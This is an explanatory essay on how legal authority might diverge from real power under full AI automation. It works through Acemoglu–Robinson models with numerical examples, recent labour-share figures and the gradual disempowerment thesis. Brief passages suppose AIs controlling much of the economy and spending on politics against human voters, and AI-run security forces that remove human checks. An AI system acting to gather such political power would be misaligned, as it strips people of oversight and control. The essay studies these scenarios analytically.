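# Legal Authority and Real Power When AI Produces the Wealth

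## Two kinds of political power, and the question AI raises

Political economists divide political power into two kinds. De jure power is assigned by laws and constitutions, such as a citizen's vote, a president's veto or a judge's jurisdiction. De facto power is the power a group has regardless of the law, because it is rich, armed or able to act together. The two usually overlap enough that the distinction doesn't matter, but some researchers think advanced AI could open a wide gap between them. If machines did nearly all productive work, people could still hold every legislative seat, judgeship and vote, but those seats and votes might no longer decide anything.

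The modern form of the distinction comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. Their 2006 paper, *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, defines de facto power as power that institutions do not allocate, and that groups have through their "wealth, weapons or ability to solve the collective action problem". Wealth pays for lobbyists, bribes and control of political parties. Weapons make it more dangerous to oppose whoever has them. A collective action problem arises when many people would all gain from something, such as a strike that raises wages, but each would rather leave the effort and risk to the others. A group's size gives it power only if the group can solve this problem.

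In *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, a shorter paper from the same year, Acemoglu and Robinson gave a slightly different list (collective action, brute force, lobbying, bribery) and said that a society's economic rules result from the sum of both kinds of power. On their account, a legal right always carries some weight, but enough wealth or force on the other side can outweigh it.

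Their main example is the American South after the Civil War. Slavery ended and the freed slaves got the vote, a huge transfer of legal power. But the old landowning elite still controlled the region's economic resources, was better educated and found it easier to organise. It blocked the distribution of land to freed slaves. After the last Northern troops left in 1877, it strengthened its control, and literacy tests and poll taxes soon took the vote away again. The South remained a low-wage, low-education farm economy much like the one before the war, with the Ku Klux Klan and segregation laws in place of slavery. Its income per head was about 70% of the national level before the war and only about 50% as late as the 1940s.

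The example doesn't fit the definitions neatly. Poll taxes were laws, so the elite was using de facto power to regain de jure power, and after a while an observer would have had trouble telling which of the two kept it in control. Automation also helped to weaken this elite. Mechanical cotton picking reduced what landowners stood to gain from cheap labour, and Acemoglu and Robinson count it among the causes of the old order's collapse, along with black migration to the North, the civil rights movement and federal intervention.

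### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a few organised people can dominate many unorganised ones is old. Acemoglu and Robinson open their longer paper with a passage from the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca, who thought such domination inevitable. Mosca wrote that each member of the majority "stands alone before the totality of the organized minority", and that the minority is organised precisely because it is a minority.

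The American economist Mancur Olson gave a reason for this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a regulation would move $100 million a year from fifty million consumers to ten firms. Each firm gains $10 million, so it will pay for lawyers and lobbyists to get the regulation passed. Each consumer loses $2, which is too little to justify the time it takes to learn about the regulation. A consumer who did campaign against it would make almost no difference to the result, and would share in any victory whether he campaigned or not. So the firms organise and the consumers mostly don't, even if the firms' owners are no cleverer or more ruthless than anyone else.

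In a 2008 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Acemoglu and Robinson built on this idea by letting de facto power respond to events. In their model, landowners choose how much to spend on de facto power, and they spend more under democracy than under dictatorship because they have more to undo. In the simplest version, the extra spending completely cancels the citizens' new legal power. They call that a special result. Under more realistic assumptions, the spending usually cancels only part of that power, though one version of the model produces what they call a captured democracy, in which elections continue for a long time while economic rules favour a small elite.

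They also describe an effect in the opposite direction, in which freedom of association and legal political parties make it easier for ordinary people to solve their own collective action problem. De jure rights can therefore produce de facto power, which is one reason to doubt that these rights are merely a formality.

### What courts, legislatures and central banks can do

A court can void a statute or a contract. It can order a company to pay damages, stop doing something, or, in an antitrust case, break itself up. But it has very little means of its own to enforce these decisions. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the executive branch, and Congress sets the courts' budget. Most judgments take effect because the losing party complies, or because a bank freezes an account when a judge tells it to.

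Legislatures have wider powers. They can tax, subsidise or forbid an activity, or require a licence for it. A licensing law can, for example, prevent a data centre from lawfully opening until an agency approves it. To use these powers, legislatures need officials who will apply the statute, courts that will back those officials, and information. A tax on wages is easy to collect largely because employers report what they pay and withhold the tax before paying the worker. A tax on income from machines would need somebody in a similar position, and the obvious candidates are the machines' owners.

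A central bank sets the interest rate it pays commercial banks on their deposits with it and the rate at which it lends to them, and other interest rates in the economy tend to follow. This works only while banks hold those deposits and while households and firms borrow, save and set prices in the central bank's currency. If a large part of commerce moved to another currency, the bank could still set its rates, but they would have less effect. The bank's power also depends on the legislature leaving its legal mandate alone.

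Each of these bodies can be a veto point, a body whose legal consent is required before something can happen. Their formal authority is their legal right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what people then do. The gap between the two is probably smallest when an office only has to refuse. A judge can decline to enforce a contract without marshals, but needs them to enforce an order that a company hand over its computers. Refusals matter to the rich too, because ownership of a data centre is a legal right that courts and registries uphold.

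### The thought experiment

Suppose full automation arrives, so that AI systems and robots do nearly all productive work and human labour earns little. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe the AI this would require, which would let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people do. Suppose also that the constitution stays the same, with no coup or machine uprising. Humans still fill every court, legislature and central bank board, and every adult can still vote. Do these people's decisions still determine what happens in the economy?

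The assumption about the constitution isolates the problem. De jure power stays where it was, and only the source of wealth changes. If soldiers or machines had seized the government, nobody would be surprised that the old offices had stopped mattering.

Growiec and his coauthors model output as coming from physical capital (equipment, buildings, computers, robots) and the cognitive work that directs it. As long as AI is a tool that people use, people's work remains necessary and they keep a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all the essential tasks alone, human thinking becomes replaceable, and the supply of computers and robots limits growth. The share of income going to the owners of that hardware then climbs towards 100%.

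Ownership of hardware is much less equal than ownership of labour. Growiec and colleagues point out that everyone has one brain, while people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They cite American figures for the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. They expect ownership of AI services to be even more unequal, because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of firms dominate the market.

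This would affect the sources of de facto power. Wealth would collect in fewer hands. The strike, the most familiar way for ordinary people to act together, would lose most of its force because production would carry on without them, though they could still march, boycott or riot. The effect on weapons is harder to predict because it depends on who or what operates them. Overall, the balance seems to tip heavily towards the owners. Jan Kulveit and five coauthors argued in 2025 that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without a sudden crisis, a process they named gradual disempowerment.

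Growiec and his coauthors recommend two standard economic remedies: giving everyone a share of capital, or paying everyone a basic income out of capital taxes. In their framework, either could greatly reduce inequality. But both require a legislature that can pass such a measure over the owners' objections and then collect the money, and the proposal assumes this ability, which the thought experiment leaves in question.

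### How far 2026 is from full automation

The usual statistic here is labour's share of income, the percentage of what the economy pays out that goes to workers in wages and benefits. The rest goes to profits, dividends, rents and interest (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The most recent official figure for American business outside farming is 52.8%, for the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). This is the lowest since the series began in 1947, down from 53.7% one quarter earlier and 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

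Workers' share of income has also fallen by a broader measure. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total of all earnings from production, in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Workers are on course to receive less than half for the whole year, for the first time since records began in 1929. The two measures cover different parts of the economy, so the difference between 52.8% and 49.6% does not represent a fall in one quarter.

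These numbers reflect more than automation, so they are a poor measure of it. Most of the decline since 2000 came before today's AI. Phillips shows that the business series was already mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) summarises a November 2026 speech on the causes by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the fall, but a downward trend remains after adjustment, and it has been particularly steep over the past year. For the remainder, Barr listed technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and workers' weaker bargaining position, and only the first of these is automation. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls, if profits rise faster.

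Nobody has a good direct measure of how much of the economy's work AI does, though Kulveit and his coauthors proposed tracking AI's share of output. The indirect evidence suggests that the share is still modest outside a few fields. Output per hour rose by an unremarkable 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. An economy close to full automation would produce a great deal with very few hours of human work. Unemployment is also fairly low. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), an MIT working group looked at more than 20 companies and reported in April that, in the AI applications it examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. These workers were still employed. Growiec and colleagues,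 writing in September, say that the full transformation has not occurred, and call AI's economic effects disappointing so far beyond narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

The concentration of wealth is further along. According to the Federal Reserve survey figures that Barr quoted, the richest tenth of American households own nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half own about 2%. The top 0.1% alone own a sixth. Any change that full automation made to ownership would start from this distribution.

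### Three meanings of survival

People who ask whether legal authority would survive full automation can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

The weakest meaning is that the office exists and carries on its business, as when a court sits, a legislature meets or a central bank publishes its decisions. A stronger meaning is that people obey the office's orders even when they would rather not. The strongest is that the office's decisions leave most people better off than they would be if a small group had its way.

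The South after the Civil War shows that these do not always go together. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying anyone the vote because of race, stayed in the Constitution, but Southern officials evaded it for decades. People generally had to obey the laws that Southern state legislatures passed, but those laws helped to keep much of the population poor, uneducated and unable to vote. Someone who checked only that the legislatures were meeting and that their statutes were in force would have found nothing wrong.

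It is easy to check whether an office exists. It is harder to check whether it is obeyed, because compliance is little evidence unless somebody powerful had to give something up. If a court never rules against large companies, for example, their obedience doesn't show that it has power over them. The useful cases are those where an office ordered a rich or well-armed party to accept a serious loss. Whether an office serves most people is harder still to check, because that requires judging what would have happened without it, and an office can be obeyed for a century without serving most people.

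## How wealth can cancel a legal right: the Acemoglu–Robinson model

A modeller can judge what would have happened without an office more easily than a historian can, because the modeller can take the vote away and leave everything else unchanged. Acemoglu and Robinson did this in a model they circulated in 2006 and published in revised form in 2008. They had the American South and Latin America in mind, and they used the model to work out when landowners' extra spending cancels all of the citizens' legal power and when it cancels only part.

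In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) treats the model as one case of a wider scheme that runs over time. The two kinds of power produce economic rules, and those rules affect how rich each group is in the next round, and so how much power it has.

### How the contest works

The model has a small elite of M members, who own the land, and a much larger number of citizens, who work on it. In each period the country is either a democracy (D) or a nondemocracy (N), and its labour market is either competitive or repressive. Repression holds wages down, which gives each elite member an extra income of ΔR·L/M, where ΔR is the extra return per unit of land and L/M is the land each member owns.

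At the start of a period, every elite member decides how much to spend on the group's political power, through lobbying, bribery or hired force. Call this amount θ, and call the elite's total spending Z. The elite's power is then

P(elite) = φZ

where φ is the amount of power that one unit of spending buys. Next, chance settles how well the citizens manage to organise. Their power is

P(citizens) = ω + η in a democracy, or ω in a nondemocracy

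The random number ω is the citizens' de facto power, which is high in times of unrest. The fixed number η is the legal advantage that democracy gives them. Whichever side has more power chooses this period's economic rules and next period's political regime. The elite always chooses repression and nondemocracy, and the citizens always choose competitive wages and democracy.

### Why the vote makes no difference in the simplest version

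Write F(x) for the probability that ω is no higher than x, and f(x) for its density, which measures how much a little extra power improves the elite's chance of winning. Write V(N) and V(D) for what each regime is worth to an elite member, counting all future periods, and β for the weight that a member puts on the next period relative to this one. Each member keeps spending until one more unit would return no more than it costs. If all members spend the same amount, this gives one condition for each regime:

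Nondemocracy: φ · f(φMθ(N)) · [ΔR·L/M + β(V(N) − V(D))] = 1

Democracy: φ · f(φMθ(D) − η) · [ΔR·L/M + β(V(N) − V(D))] = 1

The 1 on the right is the cost of a unit of spending. On the left is the improvement in the elite's chance of winning, multiplied by the prize in square brackets. The prize is the same in both lines, because the winner gets the same extra income and the same choice of next regime whatever the current regime is. So f must also take the same value in both lines. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that f has a single peak, and a member who has stopped spending because more would not pay must be on its falling side, where f takes each value only once. The two expressions inside f are therefore equal:

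φMθ(D) − η = φMθ(N), which gives θ(D) = θ(N) + η/(φM)

The elite's chance of winning is F of the same expression, so

p(D) = p(N)

Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The elite buys power until the next unit is no longer worth its price. Democracy doesn't change what the elite stands to gain from power or the price of buying more, so the elite stops at the same lead over the citizens. If the law gives the citizens an advantage, the elite buys exactly enough extra power to cancel it.

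Regimes still change in this version. When ω is high enough, the citizens win, getting competitive wages now and democracy in the next period. But democracy makes them no more likely to win the next contest. Unless it brings them some other benefit, it leaves them no better off and makes the elite poorer by the amount of the extra spending. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this waste is one reason many democracies have had disappointing economies.

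The result holds even when the elite cooperates well. If its members are patient enough and can punish each other for spending too little, the best arrangement they can reach still gives them the same chances under both regimes.

### A worked example

The values below are invented, but they satisfy the conditions of the model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Number of elite members | 10 |
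| φ | Power bought by one unit of spending | 1 |
| η | Citizens' legal advantage in a democracy | 2 |
| β | Weight on the next period | 0.9 |
| ΔR·L/M | Each elite member's gain from favourable rules | 8 |
| ω | Citizens' de facto power | Random: ω + 3 follows a Gamma(2,1) distribution |

A Gamma(2,1) distribution has the density x·e^(−x), which has a single hump and a long right tail. The citizens are usually weak, with ω averaging −1, but occasionally very strong. Negative values have no special meaning, since only the difference between the two sides' power matters.

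For an elite member, the regimes differ only in the extra spending under democracy, so V(N) − V(D) = η/(φM) = 0.2. The prize is 8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 8.18, and f must equal 1/8.18, or about 0.122. On the falling side of the hump, x·e^(−x) takes that value at x ≈ 3.29. Subtracting the 3 gives total elite spending of about 0.29 in a nondemocracy. The elite's chance of winning is 1 − (1 + x)·e^(−x), or about 84%.

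In a democracy, the elite raises its total spending to about 2.29 and still wins about 84% of the time. If it had kept spending only 0.29, its chance would have dropped to about 37%. In this example, the vote would therefore greatly weaken the elite if the elite didn't respond. But with only two extra units of spending, the elite protects a total gain of 80.

In the 2006 version, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the citizens don't try to outspend the elite. In 2008 they prove it for a sufficiently large population. Suppose that 1,000 citizens would share the same 80 units, or 0.08 each. A citizen who spent one unit would improve the citizens' chance by about 0.122, which is worth only about 0.01 to him. Spending the same unit is worth about 1 to an elite member, so only the elite spends.

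### What makes the elite more likely to win

A larger prize makes each member of the elite willing to spend more. More patience (a higher β) has the same effect, because part of the return on political spending comes later, when the elite lives under a regime it prefers. More effective spending (a higher φ) also raises the elite's chance of winning, although the elite may then spend more or less in total.

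A smaller elite is more dangerous because its members have a milder collective action problem. If five members rather than ten share the total gain of 80, each stands to gain 16, and the elite wins about 92% of the time under both regimes. With ten members, there is also an equilibrium in which one member pays for everything. In the example, this gives the elite about an 87% chance of winning, which is higher than under any other arrangement that doesn't rely on punishing shirkers.

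Surprisingly, a larger η, which means a stronger legal advantage for the citizens, makes the elite more likely to win in the simplest version of the model. The elite fully cancels the advantage in the current period. Because cancelling it is expensive, each member also wants to avoid living under democracy in the next period, which increases the benefit of winning now. The effect can be very small. If η doubles from 1 to 2 in the example, the elite's chance of winning rises only from 83.9% to 84.1%. The lesson is probably that a moderate legal advantage may do little good, not that it does serious harm.

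### When the elite cancels only part of the advantage

Exact cancellation depends on the following assumptions:

- A unit of spending buys as much power in a democracy as in a nondemocracy.
- Each extra unit of political effort costs the elite the same as the one before.
- Democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power, and does not change the distribution of ω in some other way.
- The elite can impose its preferred economic rules as soon as it wins.
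- Ending a democracy takes no more power than changing its economic rules.
- Some spending is worthwhile for the elite under both regimes.
- The citizens greatly outnumber the elite, so that only the elite spends.

The first is the easiest to doubt. Democracies usually make it harder to buy politicians or hire armed men, even if they don't prevent it. If φ falls from 1 to 0.5 in a democracy and the other values stay the same, the elite wins about 87% of the time in a nondemocracy and about 71% in a democracy. The vote becomes useful because the elite no longer finds it worthwhile to cancel all of η. A democracy is also more likely than a nondemocracy to be followed by another period of democracy, which is not true under full invariance.

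Delay has a similar effect. If earlier democratic decisions take time to undo, an elite that wins power in a democracy can at first repress wages only partly. Winning is therefore worth less to it, and it wins less often. But the delay also makes democracy worse for the elite, so an elite that is still in charge spends more to prevent democracy.

Partial cancellation seems the better default for real countries, since the seven assumptions are unlikely to all hold exactly. Even when cancellation is only partial, counting votes and vetoes would overstate the citizens' power, because some of the opposing spending happens only when citizens have these rights.

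### Captured democracy

Another change to the assumptions gives a gloomier result. Overthrowing a constitution is usually harder than changing economic policy, so Acemoglu and Robinson require the elite to beat the citizens by a margin, ξ, before it can end a democracy. With a smaller lead, it can still set the economic rules. They also assume that large values of ω are always less likely than small ones.

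Under these conditions democracy may last a long time, yet the elite gets its preferred economic rules more often in a democracy than in a nondemocracy. In a democracy, political spending can bring the elite low wages now and perhaps the end of democracy. The second benefit is weaker for an elite that already controls a fairly secure regime, so the elite spends much more under democracy. This spending more than cancels the citizens' legal advantage.

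Suppose, for example, that ω + 2 follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, η is 1, ξ is 2, and the other values are those in the table. The elite then gets its economic rules in about 88.5% of democratic periods and 87.5% of nondemocratic ones. It ends democracy in only about 15% of democratic periods, so democracy would look fairly durable to someone who watched only the constitution.

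In the 2008 version, the citizens keep choosing this regime because democracy provides public goods that they value even when they lose on wages. The ranking of the two regimes depends on which values of ω are most likely. If moderate values are, the elite may get its way no more often in a democracy than in a nondemocracy.

In *Persistence and Dysfunctional Democracies*, Acemoglu (2019) draws on work by Anderson, François and Kotwal to offer village government in the Indian state of Maharashtra as a possible real case. Elections there are free, with little fraud or coercion, and villagers seem to believe that the process works. But landowners from the leading caste, the Marathas, dominate politics and often undermine programmes to help the poor. In villages they control, wages are lower even though farm productivity and profits are higher. This fits a captured democracy quite well, but it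 doesn't establish the model's mechanism, because the Marathas also dominate where they are numerous and vote as a bloc, which is a use of de jure power.

### When democracy becomes permanent

So far the elite has always found it worthwhile to fight, but it may give up if the citizens' legal advantage, η, is large enough. Suppose that η exceeds any weakness the citizens could have in organising, so that ω + η is always above zero. An elite that spends nothing, or only slightly more, is then certain to lose in a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson show that there can be an equilibrium in which the elite stops spending once democracy arrives, and democracy lasts forever. Democracy is then what economists call an absorbing state. A stronger legal advantage therefore slightly helps the elite over some range, but beyond that range it can defeat the elite permanently.

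This result is less reassuring for two reasons. Even with a large η, there may also be an equilibrium in which the elite keeps fighting, and which one occurs may depend on what people expect. The proof also covers only whether a small outlay would be profitable. A single very rich member of the elite might still gain from an outlay large enough to overcome the citizens' advantage on its own, so it is safer to read the result as showing a direction than as giving a threshold that a constitution could aim for.

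Acemoglu and Robinson think reform works best when it makes several changes at once. A country that introduces democracy could also limit what elite money can buy, or reduce what the elite stands to gain from winning. Their example is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and also abolished trading monopolies.

### What full automation would change

The 2006 and 2008 papers are about landowners, so the claims about AI below are inferences from their equations.

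Taken literally, the model has an optimistic implication. The elite fights for political control because control gives it cheap labour. Under full automation it needs no labour, so ΔR falls to zero and it has no reason to fight for control. Mechanical cotton pickers had a mild version of this effect on Southern landowners.

But owners of machines could still lose income to taxes set by a legislature. In their shorter 2006 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson note that any economic rule affecting the elite's income could replace wages in the model. The natural replacement here is a tax on income from AI, and the elite's gain becomes the tax it avoids. In Growiec and colleagues' intermediate scenario, in which AI does only some of the essential tasks, owners could have reason to fight over both wages and taxes.

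The tax could be very large. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, note that rich countries raise most of their revenue from labour income, which may shrink just when people most need redistribution. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they write that the main tax burden will have to move off labour. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make inequality grow without end. According to a critical reply, Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Trammell and Patel see a progressive worldwide tax on capital as nearly the only way to prevent extreme inequality. If they are right, owners would gain most by blocking the measure that would matter most to everyone else.

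Growth could raise the stakes further. If each elite member's gain in the worked example increases from 8 to 80, and influence costs no more than before, the elite's chance of winning rises from 84% to over 98%. That is probably too pessimistic. Politicians would likely cost more to buy in a much richer economy. The model also assumes that an extra million is worth the same to a billionaire as to anyone else, but very rich people might not fight hard over a tax they would barely notice.

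There is good reason not to expect a fiscal crisis soon. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, calculated that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year before US tax revenue dropped at all. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. Even after such a drop, economic growth would restore revenue by the following year. This calculation has little bearing on full automation, which would take labour's share far below 52% and keep it there.

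#### Weaker citizens

Full automation would also weaken the citizens (a lower ω in the model) by making strikes less effective. To replace workers' current leverage, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving every citizen control over a small portion of computing power, to use or rent out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that AI loyal to the dictator could end this dependence.

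In the simplest version, a uniform fall in ω has no effect on who wins, for the same reason that η has none. If every possible value of ω falls by 0.2, the elite spends 0.2 less in total and keeps the same 84% chance of winning. Losing the power to strike would at first only make political control cheaper for the elite. The elite's chance starts to rise once it has no more spending to cut. If ω falls by 3 in the example, the elite spends nothing under either regime and wins about 91% of the time in a democracy and 98% in a nondemocracy. The vote then makes some difference again, but it only raises the citizens' chance of winning from about 2% to 9%.

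How often ω is very high may matter more than its average. Citizens in the model win in the rare periods when they are unusually strong, such as during a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that if very high values of ω became impossible, the elite could win every time and democracy would never return. Automated police and soldiers that never refused an order might rule out those values, even if ordinary protest continued much as before.

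#### A smaller elite with better tools

M might shrink if a handful of firms come to own most of the important AI systems. M should count only the people who decide on political spending, and they could be far fewer than the shareholders. They might also be patient, which strengthens an elite in the model. Patel expects the eventual winners to be the descendants of today's "most patient and sophisticated" AI investors. However, the model treats the elite as unanimous. Even a few AI companies, if their interests were opposed, might spend much of their money against each other.

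AI could also change φ. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a model in which elites need majority support for their policies and AI makes public opinion cheaper to shift. In this model, a single elite has reason to polarise the public. If persuasion becomes this cheap, each unit of elite spending would yield more power. The same tools could also help citizens. The 2008 proof that citizens spend nothing on politics depends partly on how effective their spending is compared with the elite's. An AI assistant that could organise a boycott of ten million people at almost no cost would weaken that proof, and with it the case for invariance. It is unclear which side would benefit more, and the answer may depend on who controls the tools.

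The 2008 model is probably too optimistic about AI because the elite's wealth never accumulates in it. The elite's spending depends on what it could win, not on what it owns. In Acemoglu's wider scheme, by contrast, winning makes a group richer and so more powerful in the next period. An elite that blocked a capital tax for twenty years would have much more money in the twenty-first, so a legislature that waited to see how automation turned out might be too late to pass the tax.

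The elite discussed so far consists of people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the possibility that AIs themselves control a large part of the economy while humans keep the right to vote and to regulate them. If the AIs could spend money on politics and had something to gain from it, invariance would be a reason not to rely on that right alone. The AIs might also overcome the collective action problem more easily than landowners did, particularly if many of them were copies of one system. In this scenario, the human owners of AI companies would be on the citizens' side, with little wealth of their own to spend.

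## The view that legal authority becomes empty when people are not needed

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens' de facto power rises and falls by chance, and the model doesn't explain why they have any. One explanation is that governments and employers need people's work, so people can do damage by withholding it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need has probably done more than elections to make governments treat people well. The paper also argues that if the need disappeared, elections would lose much of their force, even if the constitution stayed the same.

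### Explicit and implicit alignment

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean how far an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the term to whole institutions. They think today's economies and states are fairly well aligned, though far from perfectly or justly, partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting and boycotting companies. This is explicit alignment. There is also implicit alignment, which arises because an institution that runs on human labour and thought has to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative, whether or not anyone votes for that. Every society so far has depended on people in this way, so the effects are easy to miss.

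David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, gave a historical example in an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026. He drew on the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account that Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because musket armies needed educated soldiers, and that the elite disliked the idea but had to keep up with rival armies. Duvenaud suggests that if military competition gave ordinary people schools and eventually more power, it could also take both away.

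Depending on people can also be a reason to repress them. Landowners in the American South repressed black workers because they needed their labor. Duvenaud's claim is modest: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even the North Korean government, he says, has to feed its farmers and soldiers. It is plausible that being needed limits how badly people are treated, but this gives much less support to the idea that dependence produces rights, since North Koreans have hardly any.

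### Money, force and law

Kulveit and colleagues describe three things that a state gets from its people: tax revenue, security forces and a working legal system. The argument about tax has these steps:

1. Governments raise much of their money from people's work. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, puts taxes on employment at about 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in Britain in 2024.
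2. A government that needs this money has a reason to keep its people productive, which means educating them and leaving them fairly free.
3. If AI systems produce most of the output, the money has to come from AI profits.
4. The government can then neglect its people without losing much revenue.
5. One of the main historical pressures for democracy therefore weakens, as it may already have done in states that live on oil.

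The third step assumes a legislature that can tax AI profits. It would have plenty of money even if most people were out of work, and less reason to care what they thought. Dorrell warns that a government in this position might respond to a narrower group of corporate interests. It would still depend on somebody, so the tax argument on its own is a better reason to expect rule by a few owners than a state that answers to nobody.

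On this view, even dictators depend on their supporters. Any government needs soldiers and police, so it can't treat them or the communities they come from too badly. Obedient machines would remove this need, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew. Duvenaud adds that human soldiers make it easy to find out who is in charge. If a man announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can call soldiers they know to check. They couldn't do that if a few administrators controlled a robot army.

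In law, part of the problem is that people might lose their understanding of the rules. They now write, interpret and enforce the law, using their own judgement at each stage. AI systems already help to draft contracts and analyse legal documents. If they also drafted statutes and decided cases, people would have fewer chances to use that judgement, and the law might become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. This argument is less convincing than those about money and force, because most people already can't follow tax law unaided, and AI might explain statutes as readily as it complicates them. Still, if AI did this work, legislators and judges might no longer understand their own decisions.

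Officials would still have ordinary reasons to automate. AI administrators could be faster and cheaper than human ones, and foreign rivals might already be using them. If the government successfully controlled its AI administrators, they would not take bribes or build followings of their own. A minister could find these reasons persuasive without wishing to weaken democracy.

### Elections that continue but mean less

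Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than today, but their share of influence over what happens shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the economy around them is enormous.

Relative disempowerment could look like good government, with less crime and petty corruption, higher tax revenue and better public services. Elections would continue. Politicians would still decide which laws to pass, but they would ask AI systems what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law is. Other AI systems would carry out the laws. Oversight boards would still meet, but they might be unable to check the work without relying on more AI. In the paper's words, democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful".

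Duvenaud expects voters to notice. Candidates would promise to protect human jobs, win, and then find no workable way to slow automation. At the next election, voters would choose someone else, who would fail in the same way. He also points to the British monarchy, which gradually lost control of the state as Parliament and the press took over the important discussions and decisions.

The monarchy is a good example of formal authority outlasting real authority, but it isn't a very frightening one, because the royal family stayed rich and the power it lost went mostly to people who had to answer to voters. Duvenaud's other comparison is with the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but largely missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became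 much richer.

Absolute disempowerment requires more to go wrong. A state might pursue only its own survival and come to treat human decision-making as a security risk. AI systems might also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Duvenaud thinks this would happen late, perhaps after a long and comfortable period in which the machine economy kept doubling until some basic resource ran short.

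### Why a legislature might fail to correct the economy

The legislature could tax capital and pay everyone a basic income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy also influences the legislature. A company can lobby against a law that would regulate it, and can use advertising and media ownership to change what voters want. The tobacco industry tried to influence both politicians and public attitudes for decades. These methods don't inherently favour the public, and as firms replace workers, the firms have more money to spend on them while the workers have less.

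This resembles Acemoglu's wider scheme, in which wealth and power build on each other. But the remedy can cause trouble even if the legislature passes the tax and the payments begin. Citizens would then live on money from the state while contributing little to it, so the state would gain the economic leverage over them that they once had over it. A later government could cut the payments or attach conditions. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because protecting people from the economy has made them more dependent on the good behaviour of the state.

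Duvenaud thinks a basic income would also make politics more bitter. People who earn their own living can usually succeed without taking much from others, but if everyone lived on a fixed pool of public money, a larger payment to one group would mean a smaller payment to another. With no job and only one source of income, people would have the time and the motive to protest constantly, and he expects governments would restrict protest in order to stay stable.

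Other institutions may not help, because they face similar pressures even if nobody conspires to replace people. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human analysts may fall behind its rivals.

These arguments show how correction could fail, but leave out most of what might make it succeed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects AI to provoke mass movements and social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, and thinks these reactions could slow or reverse the trend. The criticism seems largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues do recommend regulation, taxes on AI income and international agreements, but they say little about how likely people are to adopt them.

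Some resistance has already succeeded. Dorrell reports that striking American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment, and that Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting in 2023, after striking for nearly five months. But both groups won by refusing to work, which would achieve little under full automation. Strikes are more likely to work early, while employers still need the strikers.

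### The power to stop work

An online essay, *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, extends this point about strikes to political power in general. Truck drivers can halt deliveries, police can stand back from a protest and soldiers can mutiny, so people can in effect veto a political order by withdrawing their work. According to the essay, a group has power if it can coordinate and either has the means of violence or does work the state needs. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were dispersed and illiterate. Soviet citizens were literate and did essential work, but surveillance and censorship stopped them from organising. Workers in modern democracies can both organise and stop the economy. After full automation they could no longer stop it, and AI surveillance might also prevent them from organising.

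On this account, people could lose their leverage even if everyone still had a job. They might move into work where customers want a human being, such as therapy, fitness instruction or cooking in private homes. A national strike by personal chefs would put little pressure on a government. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, but strikes in the remaining 20% can still paralyse the country. A democracy might therefore seem healthy until machines replaced the last drivers and dockworkers. The essay concedes that this makes the theory hard to falsify, since it is consistent with every democracy that survives until then.

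Pensioners are a serious counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet the essay describes the older generation as the most powerful group in every Western country. Their votes evidently give them power even though they cannot threaten to strike. But pensioners also live among workers, many of whom are their children and expect to retire themselves, so it is hard to know whether pensioners' position would last in a country where nobody worked.

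### Contributors and claimants

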